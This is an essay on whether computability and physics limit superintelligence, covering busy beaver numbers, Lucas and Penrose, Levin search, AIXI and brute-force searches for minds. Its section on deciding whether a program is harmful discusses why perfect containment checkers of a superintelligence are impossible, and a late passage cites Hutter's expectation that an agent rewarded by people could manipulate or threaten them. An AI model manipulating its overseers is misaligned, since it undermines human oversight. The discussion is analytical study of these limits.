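BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* credits the bound for six states to a machine that a contributor called mxdys found in June 2025. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below. The value of that tower is the height of a second tower of 10s, whose value is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that nobody could physically write such numbers out in standard notation.

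Radó thought in 1963 that even S(4) was hopeless for the time being. Allen Brady, who later determined S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). By then Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the winning machine, but proving that it wins meant showing that any five-state machine that runs longer never halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, most of whose members had no academic post, proved this in 2024.

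There are about 16.7 trillion five-state Turing machines, or 181,385,789 without the redundant ones. The group wrote programs called deciders, each of which can determine whether the machines in a large family halt. The deciders could not resolve thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines starts looping only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

S(6) remains unknown partly because of a machine called Antihydra, discovered in June 2024. In effect, Antihydra starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, like heads and tails, so Antihydra almost certainly never halts. Nobody has proved this, and finding S(6) requires a proof, according to BusyBeaverWiki.

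*At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a system, built on Google's Gemini model, that looks for such arithmetical rules in records of six-state machines running and then proves them. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026), the system found rules for eleven machines that nobody had documented before. Such a rule lets a computer skip a huge number of steps at once, so it works like an enormous increase in speed. It is still unknown whether the eleven machines halt.

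Larger machines can represent famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checked code. The 744-state machine therefore never halts. No one could have learned this by running it at any finite speed, because however long it had run, it might still have halted later.

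A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the axioms behind most modern mathematics. If these axioms are consistent, they can't prove the value of S(748), because such a proof would establish their consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. By 2025 others had reduced the machine to 636 states, and a claimed reduction to 432 still needed checking. Aaronson conjectures that 20 states are enough.

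### Whether undecidability limits intelligence

The argument that undecidability limits intelligence starts from the premise that any artificial mind is a program, so a Turing machine could run it. No Turing machine can solve undecidable problems, such as the halting problem. If a mind far above the human level would have to solve problems that humans can't solve even in principle, and those problems are the undecidable ones, then no artificial mind can be far above the human level.

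The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann published a detailed argument of this kind in 2012. He thought an ordinary Turing machine, which receives one input and then works towards an answer, was a poor model of a mind, because people keep receiving input and changing. He therefore modelled minds as Turing machines that run indefinitely and can receive "advice", a string of outside information that depends only on how much input has arrived so far. The advice may be something no program could compute.

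With the right advice, such a machine can even solve the halting problem. For programs of a given length, the advice only needs to identify the halting program that runs longest. The machine can then run that program alongside the one in question. If the longest-running program finishes first, the other will never halt.

In theory, this gives infinitely many levels of mind above the human one. But the proof shows only that the right advice exists, and Wiedermann saw no realistic way for anyone to obtain it. Computing power can't replace it either, because the busy beaver function grows faster than any exponential. He concluded that machines will never solve kinds of problems that humans can't solve in principle, though he expected them to solve the same problems much faster and more reliably.

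That last point supports most of the case for speed. A machine that solved every problem humans can solve, but much faster and more reliably, might well meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. What a mind could solve in principle is also a poor standard for comparison, because by that standard a Commodore 64 with unlimited disks is equal to any computer anyone will ever build.

Undecidability means only that no single method works for every program. For any one program, a trivial program gives the right answer, since either "it halts" or "it never halts" is correct and a program can print it. The hard part is knowing which is correct, and mathematicians work this out case by case with whatever methods they can find, as they did for all the five-state machines and for the 744-state machine. No theorem rules out a mind that could settle, in an afternoon, every case humans can solve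 and many that people have failed to solve.

Even if the limit is real, it doesn't determine how far a machine could surpass humans. The speed of light limits both bicycles and space probes, yet a probe can travel thousands of times faster than a bicycle.

The premise that a Turing machine could run any artificial mind is plausible but unproved. Hutter assumes something stronger, that a Turing machine can calculate everything in nature, including the human mind, though he adds that his conclusions seldom depend on it. *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024) discusses a weaker claim, that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical device can compute. As far as anyone knows, this holds for quantum computers too. A quantum bit can be in any of infinitely many states, but measuring it yields only a single 0 or 1, so it does not provide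 the unlimited storage some people have hoped for.

Grabowska and Gunia infer that quantum computers can't lead to superintelligence, partly because they can't perform hypercomputation (computing what no Turing machine can). That inference is weak because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which they quote, doesn't require computing anything uncomputable.

### Lucas and Penrose on human insight

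If humans are subject to the same limits as machines, undecidability can't explain why machines should stay near the human level. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that humans are not subject to these limits, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

Suppose someone claims that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. Gödel's method produces a statement G that in effect means "F does not prove this statement". If F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. The mathematician can follow this argument and see that G is true, so the mathematician's reasoning goes beyond F. The same applies to any other proposed system. Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and looked for it in a future theory of quantum gravity.

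The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that the mathematician knows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To know that G is true, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of familiar axioms, but a system that captured everything a mathematician can work out might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody could check it for contradictions just by looking at it. People are sometimes wrong about much simpler systems. In 1893 Gottlob Frege published axioms that he thought were secure, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

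The philosopher C. H. Whiteley argued against Lucas with the sentence "This formula cannot be consistently asserted by Lucas". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. It would be odd to conclude that everyone else has a power of insight that Lucas lacks.

The reply is convincing, although it doesn't prove that the brain is computable. If Penrose were right, ordinary processors could not match some human abilities at any speed, but engineers who understood the missing process might be able to build a machine that used it.

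### Deciding whether a program is harmful

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the same mathematics to a safety question. They imagined a checker that takes a program and its input, including the state of the world, and determines whether running the program would harm humans. A control system with such a checker could block every harmful program and allow all the others.

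Their proof that no such checker can exist uses a program that runs a Turing machine T in isolation and then does something harmful. This program causes harm only if T halts, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem. The argument is the same as the one above about printing 7, with causing harm in place of printing 7. It doesn't depend on the program's intelligence, and it also rules out a perfect test for whether spreadsheet macros delete files.

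The proof is sound, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about every program. Engineers could still use one that allows only programs it can prove harmless. It would block some harmless programs, perhaps including most useful ones, but it would never have to solve the halting problem. They could also try to design a particular system so that it is easier to prove things about its behaviour.

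Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, works for restricted kinds of program such as those that schedule trains, but they think a superintelligence would be too general for it. They expect that engineers could make the error rate of approximate checkers as small as they liked, but never zero. They also note that people run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, but doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. That doubt may well be justified, but it doesn't follow from computability theory.

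They also use Rice's theorem to argue that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived, since no algorithm can decide which programs display superintelligence. They state the theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, which is too broad, because the number of states is such a property and can simply be counted. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense also depends on how long the answers take. Two programs that give identical answers, one in a second and the other in a billion years, count as the same under Rice's theorem, although only the first would be useful. In practice people would judge a machine by setting it problems, as they do with one another, and wouldn't need an algorithm that classifies every possible program.

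### Infinite speed with fixed memory

Halting is decidable for any machine with a fixed amount of memory. By the earlier state-counting argument, a machine with *s* bits either halts within 2ˢ steps or repeats itself forever. An observer can decide which by running the machine and counting its steps up to 2ˢ, and the counter needs only about *s* more bits. A fast enough computer with a little over two gigabytes of memory could therefore decide halting for every program that uses one gigabyte. This does not contradict Turing's proof, which allows programs unlimited tape.

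Infinite speed therefore gives a machine with fixed memory nothing that a high enough finite speed would not. The machine would only repeat its loop infinitely often, which can leave its final state undefined. For example, the three-bit program described earlier ends up alternating between 5 and 2. On a Zeno machine, which completes infinitely many steps in one second, it would alternate infinitely often within that second, and nothing in its rules determines which number the memory would hold afterwards.

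A Zeno machine that tests for halting can avoid this difficulty by using one bit as a flag. The flag starts at 0 and changes to 1 if the program halts, so it changes at most once and has a definite value at the end. Such a machine would settle Goldbach's conjecture in a second. But a machine needs unlimited memory as well as infinite speed to go beyond what Turing machines can do. The Goldbach program, for example, has to store ever larger numbers.

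An argument like Turing's shows that no Zeno machine can decide, for every Zeno machine, whether it halts. Zeno machines also face physical obstacles, because each step takes half as long as the one before. During step 62, light would travel less than the width of an atom. Step 144 would be shorter than the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, at which physicists expect present theories of space and time to break down.

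### Computers in curved spacetime

General relativity seems to allow infinitely many steps to be completed without shortening any of them. Clocks that take different paths between the same two events can record different amounts of time. A Malament–Hogarth spacetime is one in which a computer can run for ever by its own clock, while an observer needs only a finite time to reach a place from which the computer's whole history is visible. The computer runs a program and sends a signal if the program halts. An observer who arrives and finds no signal knows that the program never halts.

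Rotating black holes have this property, according to general relativity alone. The computer stays outside while the observer falls through the outer horizon and soon reaches an inner one. By then, light from the entire future of the outside world has reached the observer.

Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects prevent this. They define the time advantage α as the computer's running time divided by the time τ that passes for the observer. In ordinary flat spacetime, their bound is

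(ln α) / τ ≤ πT

where T is the highest temperature the observer can survive, in units that set the speed of light, the reduced Planck constant and Boltzmann's constant to 1.

For less time to pass for the observer than for a coasting computer, the observer has to accelerate, like the travelling twin in the twin paradox, who returns younger. An accelerating observer finds empty space faintly warm, which is known as the Unruh effect. Greater acceleration increases both the time advantage and the temperature.

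The bound is very generous. It allows an observer who can survive 300 kelvin, about room temperature, to multiply α by *e* (about 2.7) every 8 femtoseconds, or 8 millionths of a billionth of a second. But reaching that Unruh temperature takes an acceleration of about 7 × 10²² metres per second squared, which would crush any observer long before the heat mattered. At the acceleration of gravity on Earth, the formula gives a gain of only about 4.5% after one year of the traveller's time. After twenty years, the factor is nearly 1,500, so a computer that coasted between the same start and finish would have almost 30,000 years to work.

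The drawback of this kind of speed-up for superintelligence is that it slows the traveller's clock without making the computer run any faster. Everyone who stayed with the computer has lived through the same 30,000 years.

In anti-de Sitter space, a curved universe with a negative cosmological constant (ours appears to be positive), the computer is the one that accelerates. If it could survive, it could run forever while the observer waited a finite time. But the radiation around it is never completely cold, and given endless time, a particle energetic enough to destroy the computer will almost surely hit it. Borsten and Kim estimate that the computer's lifetime grows exponentially with the energy it can withstand. That lifetime can be extremely long but is still finite, so the time advantage is finite too.

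The black-hole version fails for a similar reason. The scheme needs a black hole that lasts for ever, but black holes slowly evaporate. Surrounding the black hole with radiation at its own temperature would stop it from evaporating, but would also expose the computer to that radiation. Borsten and Kim also expect the inner horizon to burn up any observer who tries to cross it.

They acknowledge that the bound is an average over a long time and that a single plunge into a black hole could beat it once, though the gain would still be finite. The constant π applies to flat spacetime, and elsewhere they establish only the approximate size of the limit. The black-hole case also relies on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity, including one that rules out permanent remnants of black holes and one that forbids signals across the inner horizon. They also assume that the observer has a body.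 An observer who consisted purely of information could travel as a beam of light and experience no time while the computer worked. The case against infinite computation is therefore strong but not conclusive.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Physics also limits finite computing speed. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He started from a theorem in quantum mechanics, by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, that the rate at which a system can move between distinguishable states is at most proportional to its energy. If the whole kilogram were converted into energy, through *E* = *mc*², the limit would be about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The computer would then be a gas of particles and radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees, and Lloyd calculated from its entropy that it could store about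 10³¹ bits.

These are upper limits, and no one knows how to build anything close to them. Hutter cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, so Lloyd's computer would match at least 5 × 10³⁴ brains. It would reach the loop in the five-state machine mentioned earlier in about ten seconds, but it would be far too slow for the full low-memory search of chess. In one second it could run through every state of a memory of only 168 bits, so no real computer with even a kilobyte of memory will ever go through all its possible states.

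Most of that capacity is parallel. Lloyd's 10³¹ bits can each change about 10¹⁹ times per second, but a signal travelling at the speed of light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten-centimetre computer. If every step needed a result from the far side, the computer could do only about 3 billion steps per second, roughly the clock rate of an ordinary laptop.

A machine with high serial speed therefore has to be small, unless each step needs only what is stored close by. Lloyd's extreme case is a kilogram of matter compressed into a black hole about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ metres across. Compression leaves the total number of operations per second unchanged, but signals cross the machine quickly enough for the operations to run in series. Its memory falls from 10³¹ bits to about 4 × 10¹⁶. The black hole would also evaporate in less than 10⁻¹⁶ seconds.

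The same trade-off applies to less exotic machines. Suppose a memory stores one bit per cubic nanometre, about half the density of DNA. Bostrom's upper estimate for a human brain, 10¹⁵ bits, would then fit in a cube a tenth of a millimetre wide, which light can cross 3 trillion times per second. Crossings a thousand times more frequent would require a cube a thousand times narrower, which would hold a billionth as much, or 125 kilobytes. Still, a machine with the larger cube could take 3 trillion dependent steps per second, each able to draw on any part of the memory, which is around ten billion times the rate at which neurons fire.

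## Finding intelligence by brute-force search

Someone with a very fast computer but no idea how to design a mind could use it to search for one by testing every program in turn and keeping the one that did best. The argument that such a brute-force search would produce a superintelligence has four premises.

- Some program of modest length is superintelligent.
- There is a test that this program passes and lesser programs fail.
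- A computer can carry out the test.
- Unlimited speed lets the computer try every program of that length.

Human biology offers some support for the idea that a modest program is enough. A person grows from a genome that holds about 750 megabytes of information, though this also takes a cell to read the genome and years of upbringing. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, cautions that evolution may have built into our genes the results of an enormous computation, which no simple program could repeat in a practical time. A search would then have to find those results bit by bit. They would still fit in 750 megabytes, but nobody knows how much more a superintelligence would need.

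### Levin's universal search

A search through programs has to handle some that never stop, and in 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a schedule that does this. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Hutter's short guide to the field, introduces the idea with two algorithms for the same problem. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can alternate between them and stop when either finds the answer, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's search extends this to all programs, giving each program of *l* bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time.

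*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple version that runs programs one step at a time in the order 1213121412131215, and so on. Program 1 gets half of all steps, program 2 gets half of the rest, and each later program gets half of what then remains. The number of partly run programs keeps growing, so the search needs more and more memory. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that works in phases and restarts every program in each phase.

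Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, and the machine has only four programs, coded 0, 10, 110 and 111. Program 0 runs forever and program 10 prints a wrong answer. Program 110 finds 89 and 97 in ten steps, including the multiplication that checks them. Each program's allowance doubles with each phase.

| Phase | Program 0 | Program 10 | Program 110 | Program 111 |
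|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 16 |

Program 110 runs out of time in every phase until the seventh, when it has 16 steps and finishes. The whole search takes at most 230 steps, compared with 10 for someone who knew which program to run.

In general, a program of *l* bits that needs *t* steps succeeds in the first phase that allows it at least *t* steps. That allowance is less than 2*t*, so the phase takes fewer than 2*t* × 2ˡ steps. All the earlier phases together also take fewer than 2*t* × 2ˡ, so the total is below 4*t* × 2ˡ. Chedid gets half this figure by assuming that the last allowance is exactly *t*.

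The factor 2ˡ does not depend on the size of the numbers being factored, so theorists call Levin's search optimal up to a constant. But for a 1,000-byte program that constant is about 10^2,408. Even if Lloyd's one-kilogram computer needed only one step per candidate, the longest programs it could search exhaustively in a year would be about 193 bits, or 24 bytes.

With unlimited speed, the constant doesn't matter. On a machine with fixed memory, Levin's schedule is also unnecessary, because a candidate with *s* bits to work in either halts within 2ˢ steps or never does. The machine can run each candidate for that long, test the result, erase the candidate and its data, and load the next one. It needs room for only one candidate at a time, plus the test and a counter. So the machine can try every program that fits in memory along with its data, but the program it is looking for must be one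 of them.

On slower machines, stored knowledge can replace much of the search. Chedid recounts that in 1985 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed building new programs out of references to solutions found earlier. Suppose a solution consists of three earlier programs of 1,000 bits each, and a reference to each takes 20 bits. The search then has to find 60 bits instead of 3,000.

Levin's method works only where a computer can check an answer quickly. Hutter devised a broader method that searches through mathematical proofs for programs that provably compute what the user has specified, and runs the one with the best proven time limit. This takes at most five times as long as that limit, plus overheads that Hutter calls tremendous. With unlimited speed the overheads would not matter, but the user would still have to write an exact specification. Hutter says the method "does not help at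 all" with poorly specified problems.

### AIXI

Hutter points out that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those tasks exactly. He proposes his idealised agent, AIXI, as such a definition.

AIXI receives observations and rewards from a world it knows nothing about, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It treats every program that could be generating its observations as a possible world. As in the Legg–Hutter measure, simpler worlds count for more, so a program *q* of length *l*(*q*) has the weight 2^(−*l*(*q*)). After each observation, AIXI drops the programs that would have produced something else. It then picks the plan π for which this sum over the remaining programs is largest:

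Σ 2^(−*l*(*q*)) × R(π, *q*)

R(π, *q*) is the total reward that the plan would earn in world *q*, up to some time limit.

For example, AIXI might face a machine with two buttons and be allowed a single press, with only two programs fitting everything seen so far. In the 10-bit program, the left button pays one coin and the right button pays nothing. In the 12-bit program, the left pays nothing and the right pays five coins. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the left button scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the right scores 1 × 5 = 5. AIXI therefore presses the right button, although it probably pays nothing. If no coins come out, the 12-bit program is ruled out, and AIXI would press the left button if it had another turn.

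AIXI predicts using a method from Solomonoff that needs very little data. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound on the method's errors. If a predictor that already knew the laws of the world would make *E* errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most *E* plus roughly a multiple of √*E*. Here extra computation replaces extra examples, the kind of gain that the free-program reading allows.

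Brute-force search doesn't replace all experience. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, then stops for good before it can learn about recharging. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities, like the reflexes of animals.

### Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI's formula depends on which programs would have produced its observations. Because of the halting problem, no algorithm can always determine whether a program that has produced nothing so far ever will, so AIXI is incomputable.

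Some incomputable quantities are limit computable, meaning that a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even though nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter argue that any useful ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, and they proved that AIXI, as originally defined for an endless future, is not.

One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good. A program that keeps refining its estimates can never establish that the two are equal, and might switch between them for ever. The original formula also depends on which worlds go on producing observations for ever, which no finite run can establish. Leike and Hutter removed both difficulties by rewriting the formula and accepting any action within a small margin of the best, which made their version limit computable. A faster machine would reach good decisions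 sooner, but there would still be no way to tell that it had reached them.

A machine with fixed memory could avoid all this by considering only worlds that a program can simulate in, say, a gigabyte. By the state-counting argument, each of these programs either produces its next observation within a known number of steps or never will. A fast enough machine with room to record what it had seen could then use depth-first search to find the exact best plan for a limited lifetime. But the real world is much larger than any computer inside it, so it would not be one of the worlds the machine considered. Leike and Hutter note that agents like AIXI typically work well only if the true environment is one of those they consider. The machine would have to rely, as people do, on simplified models of the world that happened to be good enough.

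### AIXItl

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run. It is meant to do at least as well as any program of at most *l* bits that takes at most *t* steps per decision. Each candidate program must output an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn.

1. It goes through all strings up to a chosen length and keeps those that are valid proofs that some program never overstates its expected reward.
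2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than *l* bits.
3. It runs each remaining program for up to *t* steps on everything that has happened so far. A program that runs out of time counts as expecting no reward.
4. It takes the action suggested by the program with the highest stated reward.
5. It receives the next observation and reward, and goes back to step 3.

The proofs are necessary because otherwise a useless program could be chosen every time by predicting an infinite reward. Checking them takes a very large amount of computation, but only once, at the start. After that, Hutter puts the time per decision at about *t* × 2ˡ. For programs of up to 100 bits that may each take a million steps, a decision takes about 10³⁶ steps. Doubling *t* or adding one bit to *l* doubles this figure.

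In Hutter's description, each candidate resumes where it stopped at the last decision, so the machine may have to store up to 2ˡ half-finished calculations. A very fast machine could instead keep only a record of past events and rerun each candidate from the beginning.

AIXItl is a short program, since its length grows only with the logarithm of its limits. Hutter proves that its estimate of its own reward is always at least as high as that of any other program within those limits, if a short enough proof shows that the other program never overestimates its reward. He concludes that if any Turing machine can outperform human intelligence, AIXItl can too, though more slowly by a very large constant factor. He considers its blind search inferior to human thinking only in speed.

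The requirement for proof is a serious restriction because AIXItl excludes programs that make excellent decisions but can't justify them with a proven estimate of reward. The fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of the house couldn't explain why, and AIXItl would pass over a program with the same talent in favor of a mediocre one that had the required proof. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, good decisions ever come entirely without justification, but he accepts that the justification may not translate into a usable estimate of reward. He also notes that programs have to continue strategies that others began, which is hard in the middle of a chess game.

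### The ceiling on the Legg–Hutter scale

AIXI has the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure, so intelligence on that scale has an upper limit. At face value, this rules out an intelligence explosion. Hutter gives the example of a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, where perfect strategies are easy to learn and a superintelligence would draw against a careful child. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but a player in our universe can only approach it.

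How much room this leaves depends on where humans are on the scale. Hutter doubts that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals, though he can't rule it out. He also sees no good argument that humans are near the top even of what biology allows.

A small gain in score can also have large effects. Hutter compares this to sports in which a split second decides who wins everything. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives an example from chess. Based on their ratings, the program Komodo in 2016 should have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, which would give it about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. The advantage compounds further for an agent that faces thousands of decisions in a row.

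Whether progress looks bounded can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord points out that a system's reliability can't exceed 100%, but its average time between failures can rise without limit as reliability approaches 100%. Improving from 99.9% to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to reliability but cuts the number of failures by 90%.

A maximum score is therefore a poor guide to how far a machine could surpass people. Even a machine with that score would not be omniscient. Ord notes that an optimal reasoner would still have to run experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game stacked against it, and might find some chaotic systems impossible to predict.

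### Simulated evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works, and a fast computer could imitate the process. It would generate variations on a simple creature, let them compete, copy the winners with small changes, and repeat. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines whether this would work.

They estimate the computing power needed from the number of neurons alive at any time. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, and even if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, the total would be 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year would then take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The figures they list for the simplest neurons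 seem to give a lower end of about 10³⁴ instead. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 performed 10¹⁶ operations per second.

Engineers could search for intelligence more efficiently than evolution did. They can select for intelligence directly, skip the evolution of cells and immune systems, and step in when a population gets stuck. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and find no good basis for choosing between these figures.

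With unlimited speed, the number of operations no longer matters, but memory still does. Storing a single bit for each of 10²⁵ neurons takes more than a trillion terabytes. A fast machine could instead simulate creatures one at a time and keep only their genomes. A thousand genomes the size of ours would fit in 750 gigabytes. A population this small might need many more generations, but a fast machine could run them. Creatures that have to compete or cooperate with one another would still need to be in memory together.

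Our own evolution may also be weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is easy to evolve. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1,000 planets with life. Anyone who wonders how hard it is would still live on a planet where it had evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

How much this selection effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. According to the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. If intelligence evolves easily, there are far more observers, so our existence is strong evidence that it does. According to the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Our existence is then little evidence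 by itself, and we have to rely on the details of the evolutionary record.

One such detail is how often cleverness has evolved. In slides on the same subject, Shulman points to octopuses, crows and elephants, whose last common ancestor resembled a flatworm. Clever animals apparently evolved from that ancestor several times. Even so, the last step to human intelligence might have been extraordinarily lucky, or that ancestor might already have had an unusually adaptable nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many specific ways in which intelligence might be hard to evolve, but not the general possibility.

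This matters a great deal for forecasts about real computers, but much less when speed is unlimited. If one planet in 10^1,000 produces intelligence, a fast enough machine can simulate 10^1,000 planets one after another. It would then need a way to identify which one had produced it.

### A trillion times more computation

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) asks what AI developers could have built with the methods of 2020 if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016. The largest projects would have gone from about 10²³ operations to 10³⁵. Kokotajlo describes five possibilities.

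- A game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on 30,000 video games and on predicting text and video.
- A language model with 10¹⁷ parameters. Thousands of copies work together like a bureaucracy, and the best bureaucracies go through further rounds of selection.
- Simulated evolution in a virtual world the size of a planet. This would need about 10⁴¹ operations by one estimate, so the simulation would have to be a million times more efficient than nature.
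- Automated engineering, in which a program invents, simulates and improves thousands of versions of each design.
- A rough copy of a scanned human brain, which a search adjusts through 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Kokotajlo estimates a 90% chance that at least one such project would lead to transformative AI within five years. By "transformative" he means comparable in effect to the industrial revolution, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

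The thought experiment originally assumed only faster computing, but an edit to the post adds a trillion times more memory and bandwidth. The language model would need the extra memory because its parameters, at 16 bits each, would fill 200,000 terabytes, more than half a million times as much as the parameters of GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. It would also need 10¹⁷ pieces of training data, which neither speed nor memory supplies. The brain project would be much more feasible with speed alone, because a computer could run the brains one after another in the same memory.

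In the comments, the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked why, if the brain project was so promising, nobody had done the same for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. By Shah's estimate, a small search of this kind would cost about three dollars. He expected the human version to produce endless gibberish because it left so much unspecified, including how the neurons connect and how signals get in. Kokotajlo replied that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, since their genes can specify each neuron individually, while a large brain has to rely on general rules.

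That reply has some force, and unlimited speed would help with Shah's point because a machine could try every way of filling in the details. But it would need a way to identify the right one. In describing the brain project, Kokotajlo doesn't say what score the search would use to tell a promising brain from a bad one.

### The missing test

When Levin's search is used to factor a number, the machine can check candidate factors by multiplying them. In mathematics, it can check candidate proofs with a proof checker. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense also covers social skill and wisdom, and nobody has written a program that reliably scores a peace treaty or a piece of moral advice. The Legg–Hutter measure can't serve as the test because, like AIXI, it is incomputable.

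An ordinary exam doesn't solve the problem, because a brute-force search finds every program that can pass, including those that pass by luck. A program that answers 20 yes-or-no questions at random gets them all right about once in a million attempts, so roughly a million of the trillion or so 40-bit programs would pass by luck. To exclude lucky programs, the exam has to contain more questions than the candidates have bits. Candidates of 750 megabytes would need more than 6 billion yes-or-no questions with known answers. A fast machine can write and mark that many in arithmetic, but not in medicine, where the answers have to come from outside the machine. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes that Levin's search assumes a fast way to verify a candidate, and adapts the method to tasks that involve chance, where a single success proves little.

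Even a long exam selects only for a high score, no matter how a program gets it. On a mathematics exam, one of the shortest programs that passes lists all possible proofs until it reaches the one it needs. This works on a machine with unlimited speed, so the search would stop at that program, which is just another brute-force search and nothing like a mathematician. Giving each candidate a strict time limit, as AIXItl does, would exclude it. If people give the rewards instead, Hutter expects that a sufficiently intelligent agent could raise its score by manipulating or threatening them.

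Ord made a similar point about existing methods in August 2026. Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord thinks that even with unlimited effective compute, meaning hardware multiplied by software efficiency, current designs might not succeed on tasks whose results no algorithm can rate. Such a system might still not be more capable than a human across the board.

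The best answer to this worry is that a test doesn't have to cover everything the winning program can do. Natural selection favored only traits that helped creatures leave descendants, yet it produced brains that can understand quantum theory. A computer could use a score that is just as easy to calculate. Kokotajlo suggests scoring programs on how well they predict the next word of a text, or putting creatures in a virtual world where monoliths dispense food to those that solve reasoning puzzles. Predicting every kind of text well takes some grasp of nearly everything people write about, including subjects in which no program could grade an essay.

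This answer is persuasive only where general intelligence is the easiest way to a high score, and often it isn't. Hutter observes that bacteria are very good at surviving and reproducing without being very intelligent, and Shulman and Bostrom note that in nature cleverness uses energy and delays maturity. A designer can remove some of these disadvantages, but can't be sure that no easier way to a high score remains. Predicting text has the further problem that a perfect predictor of a doctor's notes also predicts the doctor's mistakes. It might well be capable of the correct diagnosis, but its score wouldn't reward writing it. The search would therefore probably produce superhuman performance wherever a computer can check the answers. Elsewhere it might do so as a by-product, and people would have to judge the results at human speed.

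### Block's lookup table

A program that outperformed every human expert by trying all the possibilities might be powerful without being intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass for a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He attributed any intelligence it showed to the people who had decided which conversations were sensible.

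Nobody could build the table, because it would have to store around 10^3,010 conversations, assuming that an hour's conversation has 10,000 characters and each carries about one bit of information. It would need hardly any steps to produce a reply. A very fast machine could behave in the same way with many more steps and hardly any memory, by generating possible replies one after another until one passed a test for sensible conversation. Block's complaint would apply to the test, because whoever wrote a program that could recognise every sensible conversation would have done the difficult part.

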